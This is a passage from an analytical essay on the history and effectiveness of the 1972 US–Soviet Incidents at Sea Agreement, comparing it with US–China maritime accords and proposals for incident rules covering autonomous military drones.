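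The test was probably also harder than American accounts had suggested. Goldstein and Zhukov found that the Soviet squadron was on the verge of intervening directly, whereas earlier scholarship had stressed Soviet restraint. They drew on Semenov's journal, other Russian memoirs and interviews with former Soviet officers. Semenov wrote that his own commander and deputy commander "go berserk in unison."

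### Harlan County and the review of 1980

The late 1970s were mostly quiet. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Pentagon officials began to ask whether American admirals should visit Moscow the following May for the 1980 review of the agreement. Winkler found that the civilian office responsible for international security considered postponing the review or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna.

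From April the Navy had its own reason to delay the review, after Soviet ships and aircraft harassed the landing ship Harlan County in the Barents Sea. On 29 April, thirteen days before the review was due to open, Vice Admiral S. R. Foley wrote to Assistant Secretary of Defense David McGiffert, recommending that the civilians approve a ninety-day postponement if Admiral Hayward, the head of the Navy, wanted one. They did not approve it. The legal adviser M. J. Cifrino had warned that Moscow could call a postponement a breach and insist on renegotiating.

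The Americans had more to fear from that than the Soviets did. They had got most of what they wanted in 1972, and new negotiations would probably have brought back the Soviet demand for fixed distances.

The rules failed to protect Harlan County, and the harassment continued after the American protest. By then the Soviet Navy was planning to keep its missile submarines in heavily defended waters close to home, known as bastions. Harlan County had come to watch exercises in hunting submarines, which was how the Soviets would defend those waters. Local commanders therefore had a good military reason to drive the ship away, and a protest in Washington did not change that.

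In Moscow, the American delegation declined the lavish entertainment outside the capital that had been usual at earlier reviews. One delegate recalled that the Soviet officers were miffed and kept pointing out that it was not the Soviet Navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

### Shorter visits under Reagan

President Reagan took office in January 1981 promising a harder line towards Moscow, and his officials soon had to decide whether to host that year's review of the agreement. According to papers in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Navy* folder, the State Department told the White House on 17 April that it had agreed to a Pentagon proposal to invite the Soviets to Washington in mid-May. The department noted that the agreement required an annual review and that the two sides had held one every year "without fail", whatever the state of relations. In 1980 the Americans had cut the meeting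 from ten days to five and dropped the usual goodwill tour, and the department wanted the same restrictions again.

Dennis Blair, who had followed the talks from the beginning and attended one session, thought it would be a mistake to cancel them. He called them the only standing channel between the two navies and thought the Soviets valued them more than the Americans did, as "a membership badge in the superpower navy club". His advice was passed on in a memorandum to Richard Allen, the national security adviser, who approved the talks in their restricted form.

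Nobody in these papers repeated Cifrino's warning about a breach. The State Department mentioned the legal duty to meet, but it mainly argued that the agreement served American interests and had sharply reduced dangerous incidents between ships. The legal argument was probably decisive in 1980, when the Navy itself was wavering. A year later, the talks had enough supporters to continue without that argument.

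The visits became much less glamorous. The Soviet delegation toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 it met the Americans at a reserve centre in Washington and saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in suburban Virginia. For the 1982 review in Moscow, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger forbade the Americans to travel overnight outside the city. Even so, Winkler describes the talks of 1981, 1982 and 1983 as cordial.

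Cutting the tours was a sensible way to express disapproval. It showed Moscow and the American public that relations were not normal, while the officers could still discuss their collisions and close passes. But it worked only as long as the Soviets accepted the insult.

### The search for Korean Air Lines flight 007

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 west of Sakhalin Island. The airliner had strayed into Soviet airspace, and all 269 people aboard died. INCSEA did not cover the attack, because neither the agreement nor its 1973 protocol protects civilian aircraft. But it did apply when the Soviet Navy later tried to interfere with American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage.

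Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth called this "a very severe challenge to the agreement". Winkler, who quotes him, does not describe the individual encounters, so it is hard to say exactly which rules the Soviet ships broke. Ships towing search gear cannot easily turn, and the collision regulations require others to keep out of their way. Blocking such a ship would therefore probably have broken the promise in INCSEA to follow those regulations.

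The US Navy protested through the procedure in the agreement. Foley, who had been ready to let the 1980 review be delayed by ninety days, was now an admiral commanding the Pacific Fleet. As he remembered it, the Americans told the Soviets that if the agreement meant anything they should "cut it out", and the Soviets stopped. The Japanese had no such procedure because Japan did not sign its own agreement with Moscow until 1993.

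Of all the crises, this one provides the best evidence that the complaint channel can stop harassment while it is happening. But Foley gave no dates, so the Soviets may have stopped at once or only as the search was winding down, and he was speaking for the side that complained.

The protest worked better than the one over Harlan County, perhaps because the Soviet Navy had less reason to continue. Harlan County was watching exercises that the Soviets held regularly and cared about deeply. The search would end in any case, and the Soviet Union already faced worldwide condemnation over the airliner. According to Kurth, the Soviet officers at the 1984 review discussed their conduct in the Sea of Japan very openly and did everything they could to restore confidence.

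In his dissertation, Winkler notes that INCSEA became the only direct contact between the two countries' armed forces as relations soured over Afghanistan and the airliner. The officers began to use the reviews to discuss other concerns, which made the meetings more valuable but also a more tempting target for anyone who wanted to punish Moscow.

### The killing of Major Nicholson, 1985

On 24 March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson of the US Army. Nicholson belonged to an American military mission that a 1947 agreement allowed to travel in East Germany and observe Soviet forces there. Soviet missions had the same rights in West Germany. According to the American government's account, published by the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library (1985), he was using a clearly marked mission vehicle, and the sentry shot him without a verbal warning.

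Although the killing had nothing to do with either navy, Weinberger used the next INCSEA review, due in Washington a couple of months later, to protest that Moscow had neither apologised nor paid compensation. He told the Soviets that the meeting would include no social events, and they then pulled out.

The Los Angeles Times editorial *Weinberger Scuttles Sense* blamed both sides, but mostly Weinberger. He had acted over the Navy's protests, without consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, and had given the Soviets no official reason for the change. The newspaper thought he should have foreseen the Soviet reaction, and suggested that this may have been why he consulted nobody.

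The Soviets had accepted similar but milder treatment for five years, so it is not obvious why they refused this time. Blair's remark about the membership badge offers a possible explanation. If Soviet officers valued the reviews largely because the US Navy received them as equals, a meeting without hospitality removed much of their reason for coming. They also had reason to resent being punished for something the army had done, a complaint they had already made about Afghanistan. But there is no Soviet account of the decision.

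The newspaper described the talks as cancelled, but Winkler writes that naval officers met annually through the 1970s and 1980s, which fits a postponement better. It is unclear when the delegations made up the missed meeting, but the reviews had resumed by the summer of 1988, when a Soviet admiral complained about the American ships that had entered Soviet waters off Crimea.

The 1985 episode shows the limits of having naval officers run an agreement. Although they could keep their own disputes out of politics, they could not stop a defence secretary from interfering for political reasons. Weinberger kept the review from happening on schedule by cancelling the social events, without renouncing the agreement or refusing to meet.

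### Russian jets and American ships, 2014 to 2017

After the Cold War the annual meetings became almost a formality, as McKinney put it in his review of *Incidents at Sea*. They became important again after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and the United States cut most military contacts.

In April 2014, according to the Pentagon, a Russian Su-24 attack aircraft made a dozen low passes near the American destroyer Donald Cook in the Black Sea. Two years later, Russian pilots came much closer to the same ship in the Baltic. Tara Copp reported in Stars and Stripes (2016) that Su-24s buzzed the destroyer repeatedly on 11 and 12 April, and that one came within an estimated 30 feet, low enough to leave a wake in the water.

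The Russian news agency TASS noted in a headline that the ship had been about 70 kilometres from a Russian naval base. That may explain why Moscow was annoyed, but it does not excuse the flights. The distance is about 38 nautical miles, more than three times the width of the territorial sea, so INCSEA applied. Passing a ship at 30 feet is hard to reconcile with "the greatest caution and prudence". The pilots came back for a second day, so their commanders had probably ordered the passes or at least did not mind them.

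Later that month a Russian Su-27 fighter did a barrel roll around an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane. INCSEA's ban on aerobatics protects only ships, but it also requires pilots to be cautious near other aircraft, so the roll was almost certainly a violation. A few days later, Winkler called these flights "rare hiccups" in a 44-year-old agreement.

The two navies held their annual review less than two months after the Donald Cook passes. The U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017) puts the meeting in Moscow on 8 June 2016, and TASS also reported a meeting there that day. Copp's article places it in Naples, apparently by mistake. Admiral John Richardson, the head of the US Navy, said the Americans had used the review to tell the Russians that such behaviour was "just not helpful" and could lead to a collision. The two navies no longer spoke regularly, and he said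 he wished he could have more such talks with his Russian counterpart.

The review did not stop the dangerous behaviour. Nine days later the frigate Yaroslav Mudry interfered with the carrier Harry S. Truman's group in the Mediterranean, and in February 2017 a Russian jet flew within 200 yards of the destroyer Porter. The review may have helped prompt the safety proposals that Moscow began making in mid-2016, but public criticism may have too.

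INCSEA therefore failed to deter the most dangerous flights of these years. Russian pilots kept breaking the rules, even though everyone involved knew them and the Americans complained. This would be expected if the flights were meant to intimidate, because the pilots would have been following orders and their commanders would have had no reason to discipline them.

### Reviews from 2017 to 2021

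The delegations still met in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017, in Moscow in July 2018 and in Washington in July 2019. They skipped 2020 because of COVID-19 and met again in Moscow on 25 May 2021.

The public statements about these meetings are only a few paragraphs long, but their wording changed in 2019. The 2017 statement and the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) gave Russian intercepts of American aircraft as an example of the topics discussed. From the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) onwards, the statements referred to intercepts of "each other's aircraft". The newer wording is more accurate, since American fighters intercept Russian aircraft too. The change may also mean that the Russians had objected to the older wording or that the two sides had started to agree on their public language, but it could equally have come from a new press officer.

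The meetings continued through some very bad years in relations between Washington and Moscow. The Americans had cut most other military contacts, so they kept this one deliberately. Keeping it was easier than in the 1980s in one respect, because a one-day meeting with a short press release involved little hospitality that anyone could object to.

### After the invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, three months before INCSEA's fiftieth anniversary. The two delegations had celebrated the fortieth together in Washington. In May 2022, Winkler expected no similar celebration for the fiftieth. He thought the war had strained relations enough to justify ending several of Moscow's agreements with Western navies, but he argued for keeping them because the negotiators had designed INCSEA for times of tension.

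There is no available report of a review after May 2021, or of either government giving notice that it wants to leave. The available reports from 2025 and 2026 also contain no information on whether the two navies still meet. This is weak evidence that the meetings have stopped, because the Navy's earlier announcements were short and easy to overlook, and both governments might have preferred to meet without announcing it during the war. Still, the Navy publicised the reviews of 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021, so the lack of any later announcement makes it more likely than not that the meetings have stopped.

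The agreement is probably still in force. Without a notice of termination, it would have renewed automatically in May 2023 and again in May 2026.

If the delegations have not met for five years, both governments have failed to hold the annual meetings that the agreement requires. By Cifrino's reasoning, either could now claim a breach. Neither seems to have done so, and there is no sign that the missed review of 2020 or the Soviet withdrawal from the 1985 talks led to such a claim. Cifrino was right that a postponement would give Moscow an excuse to leave the agreement, but a government would use that excuse only if it wanted to leave.

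If the reviews stopped, captains would still have INCSEA's signals and its ban on aiming weapons, but the navies would lose their forum for settling what the vaguer rules on caution and keeping clear mean in practice. A collision between a Russian fighter and an American drone over the Black Sea in March 2023 raised this kind of question.

Recent evidence suggests that Russia, at least, still wants agreements of this type. In October 2026 its embassy in Copenhagen said that Denmark had refused to discuss one despite repeated Russian offers, and that such agreements had long been in force between Russia and many NATO countries. Ivan Kartashov (2026) reported the statement in *Denmark Rejects Russian Proposal on Preventing Incidents at Sea*, published in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The report does not mention the United States by name, so it is unclear whether Moscow counts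 INCSEA among these agreements, but a government preparing to abandon them would be unlikely to advertise them.

The embassy complained that Danish forces had dangerously approached Russian warships in the Baltic three times since August 2025. It said a Danish military helicopter came within 10 metres of a Russian ship in June 2026. The Russian jet had come about as close to Donald Cook in the same sea ten years earlier, and the Russian defence ministry had denied that its pilots did anything dangerous. In September the Russian corvette Soobrazitelny fired two red flares towards another Danish helicopter.

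An agreement copied word for word from INCSEA would have required the Danish pilots to approach with caution, but it would not clearly have prohibited the flares, because INCSEA's ban on launching objects protects ships, not aircraft.

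## Did the agreement reduce incidents? The counts and the comparison with China

The usual evidence that INCSEA worked is that incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years. These figures appear in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012) by Pete Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain who taught international law at the Naval War College. A 60 percent fall would be remarkable for an agreement without inspectors or penalties, so it matters where the figures came from.

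### From 100 incidents to 40

Pedrozo took the incident counts from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral who wanted a similar agreement with China. Pedrozo cites no other source for them and does not say who counted the incidents, what they counted, or which year the figure of 100 describes. He also cites McVadon for the Walker collisions, which he dates to May 1968, a year too late. That error may be Pedrozo's own, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

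The US Navy probably did the original counting, since its ships were at the encounters. If so, the two figures may not be comparable. INCSEA gave captains a new reason to report bad encounters, because a report could now lead to a complaint. More reporting would have raised the later figure, so the real fall would be larger than 60 percent. But captains may also have stopped reporting behaviour that both navies now treated as normal, which would make the real fall smaller.

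The total also depends on how an incident is defined. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) defines a naval incident as an event that endangers a ship, its crew, other people or the environment, or would do so if not corrected. It excludes acts meant to cause harm. By this definition, a crew that aims a gun at a destroyer half a mile away without meaning to fire may not have caused an incident, though it has broken INCSEA. The ramming off Crimea in 1988 might not count either, because the Soviet captains hit the American ships on purpose.

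The figure probably covers only the more serious encounters, or only those that somebody reported, because a count of every violation would be much higher. The Americans alleged eight violations around a single ship, Harlan County, in sixteen days of April 1980, which would be a fifth of a yearly total of 40. In October 1973, within the two years that Pedrozo describes, Soviet ships in the Mediterranean aimed guns and missiles at American ships until the commander of the Sixth Fleet protested. Counting each aimed weapon could easily have taken that year's total above 40.

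Pedrozo also writes that INCSEA "all but eliminated" unsafe flying and ship handling between the two sides on the high seas. That is hard to reconcile with 40 incidents a year, unless most of them were trivial.

Other writers agree that incidents fell but give no numbers. Winkler reports that they "dropped off substantially" in the agreement's first decade. Redden and Saunders call INCSEA invaluable in reducing both the number and the severity of confrontations. The evidence that incidents fell is decent, though nearly all of it comes from Americans and much of it from one historian. Very little evidence supports any specific figure for the decline.

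Even a reliable yearly total would not account for how often the two sides met. Forty incidents in 400 close encounters is a higher rate than 100 in 2,000. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, describes several benign years after the signing, before changes in American policy and strategy brought the fleets into greater contact. Some of the early calm may therefore have come from fewer meetings. The 1980s are a better test, because the ships met more often and relations were bad. Winkler found that crews still behaved correctly and professionally, with small exceptions.

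### What else could have caused the fall

Redden and Saunders note that incidents had already fallen once, in late 1968 and 1969, without any agreement. If the figure of 100 comes from 1970 or 1971, after incidents had risen again, it describes an unusually bad period, and some of the later fall might have happened anyway.

Détente probably helped reduce incidents in the first few years, since relations were improving in 1972, but it explains much less after 1979. If it had been the main cause, the old habits should have returned in force after the invasion of Afghanistan. Some harassment did return, around Harlan County and during the search for the Korean airliner, but the behaviour of the 1960s did not become routine again. Incidents had also begun to fall in 1968, soon after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, so they did not simply follow the political mood.

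By 1970 the two fleets were also about equally exposed to harassment, though still far from equal in strength. Steve Kime, a former American naval attaché in Moscow, told Winkler that the Soviet Navy of the 1960s was a constant presence and a credible nuclear threat, but not a credible force in a conventional war. Winkler repeated this in a talk for the Naval History and Heritage Command, where he also cited the British defence minister Denis Healey's boast in 1969 that Soviet warships would be sunk within minutes. Exposure alone cannot have reduced incidents, because they were frequent in 1970, when both fleets were already exposed. But it gave both navies a reason to accept rules and keep to them.

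Crews may also have changed their habits for reasons unconnected with the agreement. Soviet officers had worried in 1971 about inexperienced young captains, and a few more years at sea would have made those captains better at handling ships near a carrier. This could explain why there were fewer collisions, but not why crews stopped aiming guns at each other, since that takes no skill. Other changes came from the agreement itself. Lehman's two examples from 1983, a Soviet practice that stopped and an American procedure that changed, both followed discussion at the annual reviews.

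A breakdown of incidents by type would help to separate these explanations, but none of these accounts includes one. If the rules were responsible, acts that INCSEA clearly prohibits, such as aiming weapons, should have fallen more than close manoeuvring, where the rules leave much to judgement. Submarines offer a rough comparison, because INCSEA did not cover them under water and they went on colliding into the 1990s. But their crews were trying to avoid detection, which would have made collisions hard to prevent under any rules.

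The agreement probably did much to make mock attacks unusual. Its effect on the total number of incidents is harder to judge, and the fall from 100 to 40 is not a sound measure of it.

### The same rules with China

The United States and China have gradually accepted most of INCSEA's rules, with worse results. Their defence ministries signed the first accord, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), on 19 January 1998. The Americans kept the words "incidents at sea" out of its title because the phrase was associated with the Cold War. The MMCA set up annual consultations but, as Redden and Saunders point out, it lacked INCSEA's detailed rules of conduct. They also found that the Americans hoped to use the meetings to work out procedures for ships and aircraft, while the Chinese wanted to discuss wider political and military disputes.

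The Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a gathering of the region's naval chiefs, considered a regional version of INCSEA in 1994 and rejected it. According to Pedrozo, the chiefs saw INCSEA as a political agreement about tensions between two countries, whereas they met to cooperate as professionals. In 2000 a working group instead introduced a code of signals and safe conduct, now called the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). Representatives of 21 navies, including the Chinese and American ones, endorsed it in Qingdao in April 2014.

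CUES improves on INCSEA by discouraging crews from using harmful lasers or shining lights into cockpits, which the 1972 rules did not clearly cover. But it is voluntary, and a 2003 supplement to the code left disputes to the countries involved.

In November 2014 the American and Chinese defence ministers signed a memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air. One annex defined terms and another set rules for encounters between ships, including a ban on simulating attacks by aiming guns, fire-control radars or torpedo tubes. A third annex, on encounters between aircraft, followed ten months later.

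| Arrangement | Who agreed to it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| INCSEA, 1972 | Two governments | Binding rules of conduct, signals, complaints through attachés, annual review |
| MMCA, 1998 | Two defence ministries | Annual consultations |
| CUES, endorsed 2014 | 21 navies | Voluntary signals and guidance on safe conduct |
| Memorandum of 2014 and annex of 2015 | Two defence ministries | Rules for ships meeting ships and aircraft meeting aircraft |

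The MMCA was the only agreement in place when the worst incident happened. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed at an airfield on Hainan. China held the crew for eleven days, until the American ambassador negotiated their release. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, concludes that the MMCA appears to have done nothing to prevent or resolve the incident. The two sides held a special MMCA meeting about it in Guam, but not until September.

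On 8 March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the American surveillance ship Impeccable about 75 miles south of Hainan. Impeccable was towing a long cable of underwater listening equipment, and the crew of one Chinese boat tried to catch the cable with a grappling hook. Two boats then stopped directly ahead of Impeccable, forcing it to make an emergency stop to avoid hitting them. Griffiths adds that the Chinese lit up the ship's bridge at night and flew a military aircraft low over the ship. Two months later, Chinese fishing boats came within 90 feet of a similar ship, Victorious, whose crew drove them off with a fire hose.

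Close passes continued after the annexes of 2014 and 2015. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* responded to a 2018 near-collision involving the American destroyer Decatur. In late 2023, shortly after a Chinese fighter flew very close to an American B-52 bomber, Winkler wrote in his U.S. Naval Institute article that confrontations were reportedly increasing.

There is no count of incidents with China comparable to the US–Soviet one, which fell from 100 to 40. In 2012 Redden and Saunders could not tell from open sources whether incidents with China were becoming more frequent, but they thought these were much less severe than the Cold War ones. They noted that American aircraft flew near China very often, and that Chinese pilots intercepted most of these flights without trouble. The case that the rules have worked less well with China therefore rests on a few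 famous incidents. But several of those were deliberate and resembled each other, which suggests a policy.

### A dispute about who may be there

The main difference from the Soviet case is a dispute over the exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from a coast where the coastal state controls fishing, oil and other resources. China argues that it may also restrict foreign military activity there. In its view, American surveillance is hostile and violates the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which reserves the seas for peaceful purposes. The United States, which has not joined the convention, replies that other countries remain free to sail, fly and collect intelligence in the zone.

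Tommy Koh of Singapore, who presided over the conference that produced the convention, mostly supported the American reading. Pedrozo quotes him as saying that the text does not clearly settle the question, but that the negotiators generally understood it to permit military activities. Most countries agree with the Americans, though several side with China.

The dispute makes rules of conduct much less useful. INCSEA treats surveillance as normal, which Moscow could accept because it was watching American ships in the same way. The Chinese government does not think Impeccable should have been off Hainan at all, so a promise by the ship's captain to navigate carefully would not have met its objection.

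The two navies' behaviour elsewhere supports this explanation. Redden and Saunders found that American and Chinese ships hunting pirates in the Gulf of Aden dealt with each other cooperatively and professionally. They contrast this with the Cold War, when US–Soviet encounters were equally hostile everywhere. The same American and Chinese navies had access to the same rules near China but behaved badly there, so poor seamanship and unclear signals cannot be the main problem. The comparison is imperfect because the two navies also had a common enemy in the Gulf of Aden.

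INCSEA failed for a similar reason in 1988, when the Soviet and American governments disagreed about whether USS Yorktown and USS Caron could pass through Soviet waters. They settled the legal question the following year, but the United States and China have not yet settled their own.

### Harassment under orders

Rules of conduct work best against captains who misjudge a situation or show off. Redden and Saunders argue that the Chinese harassment was meant to make American surveillance so risky that the United States would reduce it. They borrow the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government makes a collision more likely, without planning one, and waits for the other side to leave. A Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about the safety of its people but cared more about national security.

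In 2023 Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead American forces in the Indo-Pacific, similarly said he believed that Chinese crews had "been directed to be more aggressive" so that American and allied forces would leave. These are American inferences, and neither Paparo nor Redden and Saunders cite a Chinese order. The Impeccable incident is good evidence for them, though, because the five vessels included a navy intelligence ship and patrol vessels from two civilian agencies, which are unlikely to have turned up together by chance.

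The EP-3 collision fits less well. Griffiths thinks the collision was an accident and that neither pilot took off meaning to cause trouble for his government. Both accounts could be right, because commanders may have encouraged pilots to fly close, and one of them flew too close.

Griffiths thinks an agreement can still help when governments order a confrontation. Off Crimea in 1988, both governments deliberately sent their ships into one, but the captains could speak to each other and carried out their orders with little damage. Admirals from the two navies discussed the collisions four months later, and Griffiths credits their recommendations with leading to the 1989 settlement on innocent passage. This may give the admirals too much credit, since Moscow had its own reasons to want free passage, but it is fair to say that a deliberate confrontation is safer when the captains can talk.

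China also used vessels that a naval agreement would not cover. According to Pedrozo, two civilian agencies, one for oceanography and one for fisheries, carried out the overwhelming majority of the harassment between 2005 and 2009. Cargo ships and trawlers then took over much of it. Anthony and colleagues note that coastguards, maritime police and paramilitary forces have not been part of talks on naval risk, even though some of them are heavily armed.

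A better-drafted agreement could cover the official agencies. The 1989 US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities, for example, covered the US Coast Guard and the Soviet Border Troops. Trawlers are harder to include, because a government that uses them wants to be able to say it gave no orders.

### Unequal exposure

China also had less to gain from restraint than the Soviet Union. As of 2012 it could not watch American forces around the world or off the American coast, so a rule protecting surveillance would mostly have protected American ships and aircraft. Redden and Saunders write that Chinese leaders thought an incident was unlikely to escalate, whereas fear of escalation had probably been the strongest motive for the 1972 agreement. The Chinese navy also gained prestige and money by standing up to the Americans, while the Soviet Navy had gained prestige at home by dealing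 with them.

Redden and Saunders considered ways to make China more exposed to harassment at sea. Chinese ships were surveying the seabed in Japan's economic zone, so Japan could treat them as China treated American ships. The United States could also harass Chinese naval or merchant ships elsewhere. Redden and Saunders recognised that such harassment would break the standards of safe seamanship that Washington wanted China to adopt.

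They expected some of these conditions to change over the next 10 to 15 years as China's navy grew. That period is nearly over and the navy has grown a great deal, but the close passes of 2023 suggest that this had not yet made Beijing more tolerant of American surveillance. Together with the Soviet case, this suggests that INCSEA's success depended on mutual exposure and that written rules alone would have achieved much less.

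### Ministries, governments and publicity

In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler gives a different explanation. INCSEA commits two governments, while the accords with China commit two defence ministries. He argues that a single ministry's signature does not have the authority of the whole Chinese government, and notes that Beijing has repeatedly told its defence ministry to break off contacts it had agreed to, usually over Taiwan. Redden and Saunders report that military contacts were suspended for more than a year after the EP-3 collision. The break was not complete, since MMCA meetings took place in late 2001.

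This evidence shows that China's leaders can override their defence ministry, but not that they would feel bound by an agreement they had signed themselves. Weinberger delayed the 1985 INCSEA review from May to November even though INCSEA was a government-level agreement. Still, the reviews were otherwise regular, and a leader who has signed an agreement personally has more to lose by ignoring it. The level of signature probably matters somewhat, but less than the dispute over the economic zone.

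The EP-3 collision happened before contacts were suspended, so the suspension did not cause it. The suspension does make the next incident harder to prevent, because the officers who should be discussing prevention are not meeting.

Publicity is the weakest of these explanations. Winkler contrasts the private INCSEA reviews with the present, when commanders often learn of an alleged offence from social media. Public anger can make compromise harder, and Redden and Saunders found that nationalist opinion in China rewarded officials for taking a tough line. But the 2001 collision happened before social media existed. Some of the publicity also results from failed private talks, which give a government more reason to release its videos.

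### For and against a US–China copy

Pedrozo worked on the MMCA as a Pentagon official and Winkler as a consultant to the American delegation, but they drew opposite conclusions about what should come next.

Pedrozo thinks copying INCSEA would be a mistake. He thinks the agreement worked because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted free navigation, which China does not want in its economic zone. He expects China would use negotiations to demand minimum distances, as the Soviets did, and then try to push American surveillance out altogether. He also argues that a copy would not cover the civilian vessels, would treat the Chinese navy as an equal when it was not, and would add nothing to the existing rules. Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, made this last point in 2011 when asked about an incidents at sea agreement with China: "We have one. It is called the rules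 of the road."

Some of these arguments are weaker than others. The one about status has weakened since 2012, when Pedrozo could count eleven American aircraft carriers and no Chinese ones. China now has three. He also suggests that INCSEA filled a gap because the present collision regulations had not yet taken effect in 1972, but the 1960 regulations already applied to both navies. If China ignores the existing rules, as he says, their existence is a weak reason not to try something else.

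His point about the economic zone is much stronger. A new agreement would either leave the dispute open, and the harassment could continue, or require one government to give way. He complains that China used MMCA meetings to object to American activity in the zone and to arms sales to Taiwan, but the Chinese delegates presumably saw American activity in the zone as the most important safety problem on the agenda.

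Winkler accepts that the existing accords already contain most of INCSEA's mechanisms, and that China is unlikely to give up its position on the zone. He proposes raising the safety accords to an agreement between the two governments, preferably at a summit, and keeping the reviews confidential. He hopes contacts would then survive a political crisis, as the INCSEA reviews did for most of the Cold War. Eurasia Review also argues for a binding agreement, because it would force the two sides to confront their different readings of terms such as "due regard" and "peaceful purposes".

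Pedrozo is probably right that a copy of INCSEA would not stop the harassment, but more durable contacts would still be worth having because, as Winkler argues, they could limit the damage after an accident. A modest agreement on such contacts would not require China to accept American surveillance. However, American officials might present it as a solution to the larger dispute and then face public disappointment after the next close pass.

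### Military contacts since 2022

China broke off several military contacts, including the MMCA meetings, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. In San Francisco in November 2023, President Xi Jinping promised President Biden that he would reopen them, and the MMCA talks resumed in 2024.

In September 2026 the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. The memorandum deals with the problem that worried Winkler most, the loss of contact when relations are at their worst. Its value will depend on whether Chinese officers have permission to answer during a crisis, which the leadership has often withheld. Unlike INCSEA, an agreement to communicate in a crisis does not commit either side to safer conduct beforehand. In 2001 a working channel might have shortened the eleven days that the EP-3's crew spent in Chinese custody,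 but it would not have kept the fighter at a safe distance.

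## Proposals to extend the rules to autonomous military systems

On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter harassed an American MQ-9 Reaper drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. The fighter dumped fuel, flew in front of the drone and then hit it, and the drone crashed into the sea. In *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart (2024) wrote that this conduct would have violated INCSEA "if the aircraft had been crewed".

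Several writers, including Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, have proposed rules like INCSEA's for uncrewed ships and aircraft. Their proposals are the closest anyone in AI policy has come to using the 1972 agreement as a model, though they concern military machines, not the advanced AI models that companies develop.

### Does INCSEA cover drones?

Shugart is right about the text, since INCSEA defines aircraft as "manned" military craft. The agreement required the Russian pilot to be cautious when approaching American ships and aircraft, but the Reaper was neither under that definition. A lawyer could try to argue that the Reaper was manned because someone on the ground was flying it, but the negotiators in 1972 almost certainly meant a person on board.

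If the Reaper had carried an American crew, the violation of INCSEA would have been obvious, because a pilot who flies in front of another aircraft and hits it has not used "the greatest caution and prudence". Dumping the fuel might not have been a separate violation, because INCSEA's rule against dropping objects protects only ships.

The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities has a broader definition, which begins "any military aircraft" in the United Nations Treaty Series text. It may therefore cover drones, but none of the four activities it deals with resembles what the Russian pilot did.

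Uncrewed ships have a similar problem, because INCSEA's definition of a warship requires a crew. A navy might bring an uncrewed vessel under the agreement by calling it an auxiliary. Shugart finds that the 2014 US–China memorandum and the voluntary code CUES also seem to exclude uncrewed warships. The memorandum has guidance for commanders against shining lights at a bridge or lasers at people, but none on blinding a machine's sensors or jamming the radio link that controls it.

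Better wording would probably not have saved the Reaper, because a state that wants to violate such an agreement can do so. Shugart concedes this in a longer report for the Washington research institute CNAS, *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). Russian pilots had already flown dangerously close to American ships that INCSEA did cover. If it had also covered the Reaper, the Americans would have had a clear violation to complain about, but the annual reviews had probably stopped by 2023.

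### An agreement on autonomous incidents

The best-known proposal, an "international autonomous incidents agreement", came two years before the collision. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested it in *AI and International Stability* (2021), also published by CNAS. They based it partly on INCSEA and partly on maritime prize law, the old European rules on which ships warships and privateers could attack in wartime and how they had to treat the crews. Captains then were out of contact for long periods, so governments relied on rules that captains could apply on their own. Horowitz and Scharre think machines that operate out of contact need something similar.

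The proposed agreement would set rules for how autonomous craft behave around other countries' forces, mainly at sea and in the air. Governments would also share information about deployments in disputed areas, and officers would discuss incidents, possibly over a hotline. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, though it would probably have to be in writing. Its main attraction is that other countries, which cannot inspect a drone's code, could check compliance by watching how the drone flies.

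Horowitz and Scharre also discuss having countries announce that their machines will fire only if fired upon. If every country did this, no machine would start a fight. Another measure is to mark machines with paint, lights or radio signals that show how autonomous they are. This seems less promising, because a machine can switch modes and a military can lie about which mode it is in. Horowitz and Scharre admit that a marking that others trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as having none.

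Another option is to keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as other countries' exclusive economic zones. The United States would find this very hard to accept, because the ban would stop a growing share of its aircraft and ships from conducting surveillance in China's zone.

The proposal to share information about deployments also has less support in INCSEA than its advocates suggest. The agreement requires navies to announce dangerous activities, such as missile tests, and requires captains to signal certain manoeuvres to ships in sight, but neither navy has to tell the other where its ships are going. Horowitz and Scharre nevertheless write that INCSEA established means for communicating the presence of submarines and the movements of surface ships. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, likewise credits its "notification procedures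 and information sharing". The Americans rejected twelve hours' warning of carrier launches in 1971 and advance notice of submarine deployments in the 1990s. They would probably be just as reluctant to announce where they were sending their drones.

In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre cited INCSEA's "perceived success", but in 2026 Horowitz described its effect more modestly, writing that it had reduced the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly". The later assessment is closer to what the evidence supports. Horowitz still favours an incidents agreement for autonomous systems and expects it to work best in peacetime.

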